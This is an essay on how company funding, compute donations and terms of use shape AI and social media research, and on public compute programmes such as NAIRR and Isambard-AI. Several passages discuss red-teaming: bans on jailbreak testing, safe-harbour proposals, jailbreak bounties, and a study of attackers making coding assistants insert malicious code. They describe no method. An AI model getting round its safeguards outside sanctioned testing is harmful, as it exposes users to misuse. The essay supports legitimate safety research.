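A company can change a field without changing any researcher's mind, by funding scientists whose interests already suit it without interfering in their work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection".

Suppose 100 research groups each publish one paper a year. Half study harms from the chatbots people use today, and half study risks from future models. A company gives compute to 20 of the groups working on future models, which then publish two papers a year each. The share of papers about present harms falls from 50% to 42%, although nobody has hidden a result or switched topics. The effect could grow if the extra papers help those 20 groups win jobs and grants.

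According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies influenced research on drugs for irregular heartbeats by funding and promoting scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

In a follow-up study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of selection in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a paper as tied to industry if any author had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. By this broad definition, 49% of the papers had a tie.

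The share with ties was higher in research on people sharing misinformation than in research on the dynamics of the platforms. It should have been similar if the ties had nothing to do with topics. A social media company would presumably rather see misinformation blamed on its users than on its design. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the ties changed what scientists studied or whether companies picked scientists who already had convenient interests. The share may also differ because companies have useful data on some topics and not others.

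Readers often couldn't have known about the ties, because only 20% of the papers mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The 49% may be too low, because public records miss many ties. For the journals' academic editors, whose CVs gave more detail, those records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

Disclosure is patchy in AI policy too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article that called for better evidence before governments regulate AI strictly. Five of the article's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it didn't disclose, including a vice-president at Meta. Readers would have wanted to know about these affiliations, even though the argument could still be right.

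#### Evidence from AI research

Companies fund a smaller share of AI research than the social media figures might suggest. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, took funders' names from the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers at ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022.

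Gnewuch and Ruas's figures show that industry-funded research is only mildly insular, though they call it increasingly so. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than papers in general cited them. The equivalent gap was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 72 to 75% for the others. These differences are too small to suggest that companies control the field. However, acknowledgements can leave out funders, and Gnewuch and Ruas note that companies also help with compute, models and expertise.

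The study of safety research that comes closest to answering this question compares researchers' employers instead of their funders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six American universities, and classes 1,178 of them as about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias came mainly from the universities.

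Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found that only 4% of company papers covered any of these topics, which they call severe neglect. But only 6% of university papers covered any of them, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. The gap was wider for misinformation, which university researchers were almost three times as likely as company researchers to study.

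This study can't show whether a professor with company credits chooses topics as a company employee would or as any other professor would. But it does suggest what the field could lose if universities came to share companies' priorities.

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) questioned how rigorous and neutral company research was, but valued companies' data and research staff. One thought companies that do risky research "should be more academic". Another suspected that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against universities.

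### Studying what the tools allow

Donated tools can influence what researchers study even if the donor doesn't care. For example, many academics began to study BERT after Google released it. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies may release models partly so that outsiders will test and improve them. The outsiders also benefit, since they get a model they couldn't have trained.

Researchers who are given a tool may study it more closely than its competitors and publish conclusions that its maker dislikes. For example, the British researchers who use NVIDIA's donated compute will probably find more flaws in its OpenShell software than in a competitor's product. The competitor's flaws therefore get less attention from the field.

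A lack of compute also steers research. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see who gained when AI began to need more computing power. The turning point was 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won a well-known image recognition contest. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences in other areas of computer science to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this shift.

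Compared with that estimate, the largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the change to unequal access to compute, because the text of the papers showed that large companies did more of the work that depends on compute. But the same breakthrough made AI much more profitable, which gave companies a reason to hire researchers and publish more, regardless of how much compute their rivals could afford.

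Compute grants could help some less wealthy universities return to research that needs a lot of compute. In the XSEDE study, scientists who got more of the supercomputer time they needed moved towards less popular topics. A generous grant with few conditions might therefore make research more varied, even if the donor is a company. API credits are less likely to do so, because they limit all their users to questions that can be answered from a closed model's outputs.

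### Keeping the donor happy

A donor can punish researchers by withdrawing funding, even without a contract. Imperial Tobacco used to fund an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty. Abdalla and Abdalla report that it withdrew the money after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Other faculties could infer that similar actions might put their own funding at risk.

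AI researchers describe milder worries. For *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and others (2024) collected impressions from colleagues who test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Some chose to study less serious flaws because they didn't know how a company would react. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes.

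These were informal conversations, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they reached only people who had decided to do such research, which leaves out anyone too worried to start. But people with a grievance may have been keener to talk.

Researchers do publish findings that their supporters won't like. Two of the social media study's authors work at a University of Washington centre that has received money and Azure cloud credits from Microsoft. They disclosed this in a paper that treats ties to Microsoft as a problem. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board after his work on breaking ChatGPT's safeguards, so embarrassing a company doesn't always end a relationship with it. But we can't tell from such cases how often researchers keep quiet, because experiments that nobody ran don't produce papers.

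The risk of influence is probably greatest when support comes in short instalments. A student who has to renew her credits every year may wonder each time what the provider thought of her last paper. She would have less reason to care if she received all her support at the start. To measure the effect, a funder could randomly assign winners to receive either one long award or a series of short ones, then ask people outside the programme to rate how unwelcome each group's papers were to the provider.

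Researchers who take no company money may still depend on colleagues who do. In the social media study, editors with recent industry ties handled 35% of the papers that had academic editors. A young scientist who criticises a platform may reasonably wonder who will decide whether to publish her work, although the figure doesn't show that those editors were unfair.

### What medicine can and can't tell us

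The strongest evidence that funding affects results comes from medicine. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, updated in 2017, combined earlier papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

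Some of the gap may be harmless, since a company has more reason to pay for a trial if it already expects the product to work. But the usual checks of study quality didn't explain the gap, so peer reviewers who look for poor methods might miss this kind of bias.

A sponsor can get favourable results through choices of method that look reasonable. In a 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies of Facebook. Meta's own researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when they measured benefits to users' well-being. A collaboration between Meta and academics later used a stricter one to study the 2020 US election. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that would have passed the lenient threshold but was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The correction was good practice,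 but a company could apply strict thresholds to harms and lenient ones to benefits.

Most compute grants differ from drug trials, where the drug company often designs the study, holds the data and sells the product. AWS normally does none of these things when it gives a student credits to fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model. It gains little from one result over another and may never find out which experiment she ran, so it would be a mistake to apply the 27% figure from medicine to her research.

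Using API credits to test the donor's own model is much closer to a drug trial. The developer sells the product, can alter it during the study and decides who may repeat the test. While academics were studying the 2020 election, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The researchers' paper didn't mention these measures when it came out. Meta may have had good reasons to protect the election, but the measures reduced the content whose effects the researchers wanted to study. An AI developer could likewise tighten a chatbot's filters during a safety test, and the researcher might conclude that the model had been safe all along.

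### What the terms allow

A compute grant agreement may give the donor no say over publication. The Center for AI Safety's cluster policies don't mention any right to review or block papers. The center asks researchers to acknowledge its support and state that the opinions in a paper don't necessarily reflect the sponsors' views. The acknowledgement lets readers decide whether the support matters. The center influences research through its power to approve topics and extensions.

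Some donors insist on publication. Google requires people who use its free TPUs to share their research, which is the opposite of a veto.

The rules are usually stricter for academics who work inside a company or on its private machines. Gil and Jha describe collaborations and internships that give researchers access to company clusters with hundreds or even tens of thousands of GPUs, but the results aren't always publishable. Professors who spend part of their week at a company learn what large experiments can achieve, but they often can't publish that work, so their colleagues at other universities don't learn from it.

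Access to data can come with similar restrictions. Meta had to approve every experiment in the 2020 election project, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". After X changed its policy, some researchers received notices telling them to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month, which an academic who had relied on free access could not realistically afford.

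#### Bans on testing

A model's terms of use can restrict safety research more than a grant agreement does. Unless the company makes an exception, a researcher with donated API credits must follow the same rules as other customers. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the rules of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common safety tests, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. The companies had written these rules to stop criminals, but the rules also applied to researchers.

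Enforcement was often lax, especially at OpenAI. Still, Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. In one case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refund, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

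Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their rules. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A doctoral student who lost her account at another company might never learn which experiment had caused it. If she used the account for other projects, she would have to stop those too.

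Open-weight models avoid most of this, because a researcher can download a model and test it on her own machine without an account. But they come with licences, and the one for Meta's Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if she filed certain intellectual property lawsuits involving its outputs. Meta couldn't have deleted the files from her computer, but it could have sued her for continuing to use them.

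### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to punish good-faith safety research. They called this a safe harbour, a term computer security researchers already used for similar promises. The legal part of the proposal would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts.

A student might want to test whether a chatbot will give instructions for self-harm, even though the company's rules forbid asking for them. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue her for breaking its rules or under two American laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and one against bypassing copyright protection. In return, she would have to report any serious flaw promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users, damaging systems or looking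 at private data. The promise wouldn't protect her from criminal charges, for example if a model produced images that are illegal to possess.

Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for traditional security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think this gives the companies too much power, because they could decide that any embarrassing test was in bad faith.

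Protection from lawsuits wouldn't help the student much if an automated system closed her account. Under the technical safe harbour, the company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give them access. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse by the people it approved. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but set up a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had closed unfairly. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests.

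One objection is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would apply only to people who followed the rules, so companies could still act against everyone else. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, where there is time to investigate, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking how to make a weapon has to decide quickly. Universities can help by vouching for researchers, but independent researchers may have nobody to vouch for them, and companies might accept only a few friendly institutions.

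After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which tests this covered. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited testers up to $15,000 for finding jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of harmful request. This gave some outsiders permission to attack its safeguards, but Anthropic chose them, and the proposal was meant to reduce companies' control over who gets to test.

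Researchers had also asked for an exemption from the US law on copyright protection. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the real obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms. If so, researchers need their accounts protected more than they need protection from lawsuits.

Even under a perfect safe harbour, a company could decline to renew donated credits. A student would keep her account and could test whatever she liked, but she might have to pay for the tests herself.

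### Governments and foundations steer research too

Government funding has also influenced research. Whittaker compares the technology industry's position in AI with that of the US military during the Cold War, when military funding shaped what universities studied and people who dissented faced punishment. Today, the British government wants AI safety research partly because it expects trusted AI to help the economy. That reason may appeal less to a researcher who thinks Britain should adopt AI more slowly.

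A public programme may also rent its machines from the companies it is supposed to make researchers less dependent on. Whittaker told FedScoop that the planned US National AI Research Resource, which was meant to give academics compute and data, would amount to "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" unless the government changed it fundamentally. The AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021) also argued that the plan fell short of its aim to open up AI research. Whittaker's objection is about who profits and who becomes indispensable. A company wouldn't necessarily choose the topics, since a government agency can rent machines from Amazon and still decide which projects to run on them.

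Foundations choose topics openly. The Center for AI Safety's ban on capabilities research is a stricter limit on subject matter than many companies impose. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk, the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, has drawn attention away from harms that are already happening. Others would say that existential risk deserves the attention because it is the greater danger. Three foundations, including the Omidyar Network, supported Strauss and colleagues' own work, and presumably thought research on present harms was worth paying for.

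A private foundation can have close ties to a company. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethics academics his private foundation should fund. A researcher who turned down Google's money but accepted the foundation's might not be much more independent.

Critics disagree about whether academics should accept company support at all. Abdalla and Abdalla favour sequestration, an approach from medical ethics that ends or severely limits financial relationships with industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation, because companies have data that academics can't get elsewhere and can put academic findings into practice. They prefer strict disclosure rules and editors who count independence as a strength of a study.

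Sequestration is realistic for cheap experiments. A student who can answer her question on her laboratory's four GPUs loses little by refusing a company's credits. Refusing credits for expensive experiments may leave that research to companies alone. For example, few universities could have paid for the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* on their own. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so anyone who distrusts the findings can test them without asking whoever paid for the compute.

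## Which arrangements widen access with less dependence?

Cash grants and time on public computers leave researchers least dependent on any one company, but few cash grants would pay for the largest experiments that a public computer can run. Shared hosting is much cheaper than either for researchers who only need to study a large model's internals. Donated credits distributed through a public body can reach many researchers, though companies still decide what to donate and for how long.

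| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Independence | Who it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly owned computers | Free to users; the government buys and runs the machine | Weeks to months | No cloud company can end an award, but chips may all come from one maker | Mainly researchers at institutions in that country |
| A public body that passes on donated credits | Free to users; companies bear much of the cost | Weeks for simple requests, months for partnerships | Donors choose what to offer | Similar, often including nonprofits |
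| Cash | The market price, plus any university overhead | Months to win, then time for purchasing | Highest | Anyone the funder is willing to pay |
| A broker for several clouds | Cloud prices, sometimes without overhead | Little delay once a grant exists | Users can switch among the broker's clouds | Holders of grants that the broker accepts |
| Shared hosting of open-weight models | Very low per user | Hours or days if the model is already running | The host chooses the models, but users can run them elsewhere | People who study models' internals |

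### Donated credits and public machines in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's attempt to give academics access to computing power, data and models, which mostly belong to companies. Congress ordered a plan for it in 2020. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot with ten other federal agencies and more than 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. Agencies offered time on supercomputers they already ran, and companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA donated cloud credits and other services.

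By the time the pilot had made about 340 awards, NSF had invested $30 million and companies had contributed $80 million in kind, according to UIDP, an association of universities and companies. The companies' share was 73% by these figures, but their real share was lower if they valued their credits at list prices, which few customers pay.

#### From application to use

The application was fairly simple. Under the 2024 call in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, researchers chose from a catalogue of resources and submitted a proposal. Those who applied by the 15th got a decision by the end of the month. Awards lasted a year. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists the reporting duties as two updates of a few paragraphs each and a three-page final report.

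Applicants had to work at a US institution and use its email address. Nonprofits were eligible, but a researcher funded by a personal grant would have had to find an institution to apply through.

In *Two Years In*, OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes privacy software to NAIRR, describes delays and rejections "without clear recourse" during the first year. NSF later added a quicker track for small projects and another for longer partnerships between researchers and donors. The partnership track opened in August 2025, and OpenMined reported its first approved project around March 2026.

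Free compute also requires staff to set it up and monitor it. In 2024 NSF paid the San Diego Supercomputer Center to support research groups that had won time on NVIDIA's cloud, as Bruch (2024) reported. The center's engineers set up a system for each group and monitored how well it ran. A student who received the same credits directly from NVIDIA might have had to do this work herself.

#### Who got the compute

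By September 2026 the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, but many more people wanted to use it. Nagar and Eaves (2025) estimated in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that its total capacity was roughly 5,000 H100s, which could provide 44 million GPU-hours in a year without idle time. Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some requests were for slower chips, but the first round of awards also points to a shortage. Reviewers rated about 50 proposals favourably, but the pilot had enough resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

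Most applicants came from universities that already had the most resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the most research-intensive universities, known as R1 universities, accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on national machines from 2014 to 2023. In NAIRR's first year, 69% of requests came from R1 universities, 22% from other universities and colleges, and 5% from nonprofits. Some concentration is natural because R1 universities employ so many researchers. But they also have staff who help with proposals, while professors elsewhere may have to fit proposal writing around their teaching.

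It isn't clear how many of the projects were about safety. The first call gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Later calls listed safety, reliability, security and privacy together as one of five subject areas, alongside cancer treatment and agriculture. They also invited many kinds of general AI research. NSF's announcements about the pilot give the numbers of teams, students and states, but not the share of projects about safety.

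NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects. One tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code, and another gives researchers access to the internals of language models. The other three are about crop pests, cancer treatment and knots. NSF presumably chose the five for variety, so they don't show that two-fifths of all NAIRR projects concern safety.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated that 10 to 15% of the money from NSF's ordinary AI grants went to trustworthy AI between 2018 and 2022, which is the nearest available figure. The same share of 900 teams and educators would be 90 to 135. This is only a guess, because "trustworthy AI" covers much more than alignment, and applicants for free GPUs may differ from applicants for grants.

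#### What donors still decide

A public body can choose between applicants without favouring people close to the donors, but it can only pass on what donors give it. When the NAIRR pilot began, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, Microsoft later offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design with trustworthy AI agents. An alignment researcher could have applied for Microsoft's credits only by working on chip design.

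Microsoft's projects also had to fit between October 2025 and the middle of June 2026, which is less than nine months.

Having many donors reduces the risk to the programme. In 2026 NAIRR had 28 private contributors, including competing makers of chips and models, so it could survive the loss of any one. But a researcher whose whole award came from Microsoft would still have had to stop or reapply if Microsoft withdrew.

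#### From pilot to permanent programme

According to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

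According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the new centre will run a single website for all of NAIRR's resources, coordinate the agencies and companies that provide them, and train and support users. The duties Bruch lists don't include buying GPUs. If the centre spent its entire $7 million a year renting H100s at Spheron's price of $2.98 an hour, it would get about 270, a small addition to the 5,000 that Nagar and Eaves estimated.

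The supply of compute still depends on agencies' budgets and companies' donations. As of June 2025, Congress had not fully authorised or funded NAIRR, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). A bill reintroduced in March 2025 would write NAIRR into law and allow it to accept private donations. Many of NAIRR's machines belong to an older NSF programme called ACCESS, whose current award ends in 2027.

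In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, which will bring together local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. The hubs could help colleges that rarely use national computing systems, especially if the hubs hire people to help with applications.

### Britain's publicly owned computers

Britain has relied more on machines it owns. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs and cost about £225 million. If it ran without idle time, Isambard-AI could provide 48 million GPU-hours a year. That is slightly more than Nagar and Eaves's estimate implies for the whole of NAIRR, although Britain has only about a fifth of the population of the United States.

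Researchers apply to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK government's main research funder. In one round, UKRI offered each successful project 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. Applications closed on 16 January 2026 and projects could start between 16 February and 13 March, so winners waited one to two months. They had to use their hours within six months.

At Spheron's H100 price, these awards would be worth about $150,000 to $450,000. They could pretrain three to nine models like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Most alignment projects need much less. To use 150,000 GPU-hours in six months, a team has to keep 34 GPUs busy day and night, which would be difficult for a student who spends most of the week interpreting results. AIRR has had a separate route for smaller requests.

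The government gave the UK AI Security Institute priority access to AIRR for the institute's own work. Safety researchers outside the institute can compete with other applicants for access through UKRI. Britain owns one of Europe's largest AI computers, yet the Alignment Project, a programme specifically for alignment researchers, has offered them credits from American companies.

#### A public machine with one company's chips

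NVIDIA, which made the chips in Isambard-AI, has much less power over researchers who use the machine than AWS has over researchers who use its credits. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, so NVIDIA can't suspend a researcher's account, let an allocation expire or withdraw access because a topic no longer interests it. The chips would keep working even if NVIDIA lost interest in British research.

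The dependence returns when the government buys the next machine. By then, thousands of researchers will have written code for NVIDIA's chips and its CUDA software. A competing chip could be a third cheaper and still be a bad purchase if every group had to spend two months rewriting its code, so NVIDIA can charge more.

For *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts on public computing. They consider public machines built for AI a good way to support safety research, but warn that buying them can entrench monopolies unless governments also address competition. AIRR has a partial safeguard because its Cambridge machine, Dawn, opened with Intel GPUs, which has given some British researchers a reason to keep their code portable.

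Moving between two NVIDIA machines can still require software changes. Each GPU in Isambard-AI comes with an Arm processor, whereas most servers use Intel-type processors. PyTorch runs on both, but a researcher may find that a smaller program her project needs has been compiled only for Intel-type machines. She then has to compile it for Arm herself or replace it.

#### What a machine of this size makes possible

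A laboratory can do work on Isambard-AI that it couldn't do with a modest cloud grant. Each of the machine's GPUs has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so twenty of them, or 0.4% of the machine, could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

Full fine-tuning of that model would fill the memory of about 470 GPUs, before counting activations. The largest UKRI award in that round would provide 470 GPUs for 13 days. The researcher would have to persuade the operators to let her use 9% of the machine at once, and she would need expert help to get the software working. But a public allocation could at least cover the GPU hours, which very few cash grants for alignment could.

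### Cash and brokers

Cash avoids most of these restrictions. After a funder approves the budget, the researcher or her university gets quotes, signs a contract with a provider and pays the bills. But the funder pays the full market price.

Governments can also give out vouchers for private clouds. Davies and Vipra describe these as useful for research and small companies but warn that they may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate. The vouchers work almost like cash for compute if the funder lets many providers accept them, but they are taxpayer-funded AWS credits if only AWS can.

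A broker comes somewhere in between. CloudBank, the main American example, is funded by NSF and run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with partners at the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley. It first offered services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. A researcher estimates her cloud costs when she applies to a participating NSF programme. If she wins a grant, NSF gives that part of the money to CloudBank, and she uses its website to open accounts with the cloud providers she wants and see her spending in one place.

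A researcher's university normally can't charge overhead on money that goes straight to CloudBank. At a 50% overhead rate, she would need $75,000 in ordinary grant money to have $50,000 left for the cloud. With CloudBank, she also doesn't have to negotiate a separate contract with each cloud company, and she can move unspent money between them, which she couldn't do with donated credits.

How much she can save by switching clouds is limited by which ones the broker offers. At 2026 H100 prices, moving from AWS's reserved rate to Google's flexible-start rate would get her only 8% more hours on the same budget. Spheron's price would get her 75% more, but a broker that deals only with the largest companies can't offer it. The option to switch is more useful as a backup, for instance if AWS has no GPUs available the month before a deadline.

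CloudBank can't help people without a suitable grant. A foundation could set up a similar service for independent safety researchers and include smaller GPU companies. The foundation would need staff to check those companies' security and handle unpaid bills, so the service would make more sense for fifty grantees than for five.

### Sharing one copy of a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models running so researchers can study the models' internals without their own GPUs. It uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

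A researcher registers for a key and installs NNsight, a free software library. On her laptop, she writes code that specifies which activations to save or change, and at which layer. The library sends these instructions to the server, which runs the model on her text, carries out the instructions during the run and returns the results she asked for.

This would suit the doctoral student with the probe, whose larger model needed eight GPUs when her laboratory had four. With shared hosting, she wouldn't need any GPUs if the host offered that model. The results would be small enough for a laptop. If the layer she cared about had 8,192 activations, saving them at one point in each of 5,000 conversations would take about 82 megabytes.

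Sharing GPUs saves money because they sit idle for much of a typical research project. Suppose a student rents a machine with eight large GPUs for 100 hours, at a hypothetical $6 per GPU-hour, and pays $4,800. The GPUs are busy for only five of those hours, and the rest of the time she is writing code, fixing mistakes and looking at graphs. Running the same machine all year costs about $420,000, so a host would need 88 such students to break even. Their work would keep the GPUs busy for only 440 hours, about 5% of the year, which leaves room for many more students. With only ten students a year, giving each of them money to rent would be cheaper.

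The host has to guess which models people will want, and it can drop one in the middle of a project. But the student depends less on the host than she would on the provider of a closed model, because the weights are public and NNsight code can also run directly on any machine with enough memory for the model. She could rent one and finish her experiment there.

Shared hosting works much less well for training. If one user fine-tuned all the weights, the model would change for everyone else, so she would need her own copy and far more memory. The fabric also can't host a closed model unless the developer agrees to provide it.

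According to OpenMined, David Bau, who leads the project, said at NAIRR's first annual meeting that NAIRR should be the foundation for a wider AI research ecosystem, not "a shopping bag for GPUs". His project supports that view, at least in interpretability, where a hundred researchers with separate GPU awards would waste much of their time loading the same few models.

### Is access to models worth more than compute?

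Anderljung and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2022, argued that NAIRR should offer access to pretrained models as well as compute and data. They predicted that companies would increasingly refuse to let people download their best models, partly to make money from them and partly to prevent misuse. Academics would then need APIs, and the proposed platform would support fine-tuning and interpretability research as well as prompting.

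Under their plan, NAIRR would host some models itself and connect researchers to others hosted by their developers. Researchers could spend their NAIRR compute budgets on either kind. Anyone could use most models easily but would have to apply for the riskiest ones, and NAIRR would monitor for misuse.

Cost was one of the main arguments. Anderljung and colleagues calculated that the money needed to train one large model at the time, about $9.5 million, could pay for every AI doctoral student in the United States to run five studies like the one on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, assuming 19,000 students and $100 per study.

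Models now write much longer answers, so that calculation needs updating. The bias study probably used about 10,000 prompts, with answers of around 20 tokens each. At 2,000 tokens per answer and a hypothetical $30 per million tokens, the answers alone would cost $600. Five such studies for each of 19,000 students would cost $57 million. This is still less than the $80 million in kind that companies had contributed to the NAIRR pilot, and few students would want all five studies.

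The paper also argues that academics are well placed to examine other people's models, because many of them care more about understanding a system than about building a better one, and they have no product to protect. Hosted access lets them study a large model without employing engineers to keep it running.

The prediction about downloads was right for the leading American companies, whose best models are available only as services. But open-weight models became better than predicted. In December 2026 the best one was only about three months behind the frontier, so researchers who want a near-frontier model mainly need somewhere to run it.

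The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues is still sound, though for a somewhat different reason. They expected the hardest part to be persuading a company to hand over a very capable model, but a public body can now host one without doing that. The National Deep Inference Fabric already does much of what they wanted from NAIRR, on a smaller scale.

Researchers still need access to a closed model when that is the model they are studying. Nobody can learn by studying Kimi K3.1 Pro whether a particular version of ChatGPT hides its mistakes. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer could let outsiders analyse a model's internals remotely without giving them the weights. The fabric shows that this is technically feasible for open models. A company would also have to worry about researchers leaking trade secrets or collecting enough data to copy the model, and it might not want outsiders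 to publish what they find.

Model access can't replace compute for every project. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, could not have pretrained models on filtered data through an API. A developer that hosts a model can also withdraw it, so a programme built entirely on hosted access could leave researchers more dependent than a grant of GPUs would.

Relying on open-weight models also has a risk, because the best ones come from a few Chinese companies. If those companies stopped releasing weights, researchers could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but would gradually learn less from them about current systems.

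In evidence to the British government's *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts similarly asked for more compute for academics, particularly those working on safety and on beneficial uses of AI, and suggested API access to trained models as an additional measure. Combining the two this way seems right, because a student probing a model's internals gains more from a hosted model than from GPUs, and the reverse is true for a group that filters training data.

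### Terms that reduce dependence

Researchers can protect themselves against dependence through the terms of an award as well as the choice of provider. Several programmes already use some protective terms, but donors rarely offer all of them.

The grant agreement should say that the donor can't block or rewrite a paper. NAIRR goes further and requires results to be open and publishable. EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, lets companies use its machines for free if they commit to publishing, according to Nagar and Eaves. Google has a similar rule for its free TPUs. Safety researchers need some flexibility, because a paper might describe a serious flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. A fixed delay, such as the 90 days common in computer security, would give the developer time to fix the flaw without letting it block the paper.

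Researchers should own their code, checkpoints and logs, and be able to copy them elsewhere for a reasonable period after the award ends. NAIRR expects projects to make their products public where possible, which helps preserve them. Amazon's open-source rule for Trainium grantees doesn't make their code portable. A better rule would require the donor to pay for one complete copy to another provider. For the student with 200 checkpoints, that would have cost at most about $1,700.

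Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is one of the clearer commitments of this kind. That is too short to cover a four-month conference review, but six months' notice would let most researchers answer their reviewers. Google doesn't promise any notice before withdrawing many of its free TPUs.

Including cash in an award lets researchers buy compute after their credits expire. The Alignment Project combines cash with credits, and Schmidt Sciences has let applicants ask for money to buy compute. NAIRR provides infrastructure but no direct funding. Even 10% of a $50,000 award, given as cash, would buy almost 1,700 H100-hours from Spheron, enough for many of the extra experiments that reviewers request.

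NAIRR, the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund all have several backers. This protects an individual project only if the programme is willing to move it to another provider. A programme could keep a tenth of its compute in reserve and promise some of it to any project whose provider withdraws. Fewer projects would then get compute at the start, but more of those that did could finish.

A student is unlikely to be able to negotiate any of this with Amazon, and the Alignment Project doesn't negotiate its standard contract either. NAIRR's new operations centre is in a better position to negotiate because it will coordinate all the donors. It will probably need their support for a long time. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) concludes that hardware costs and the number of researchers are rising faster than public investment, and urges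 NSF to work more closely with other agencies and vendors.

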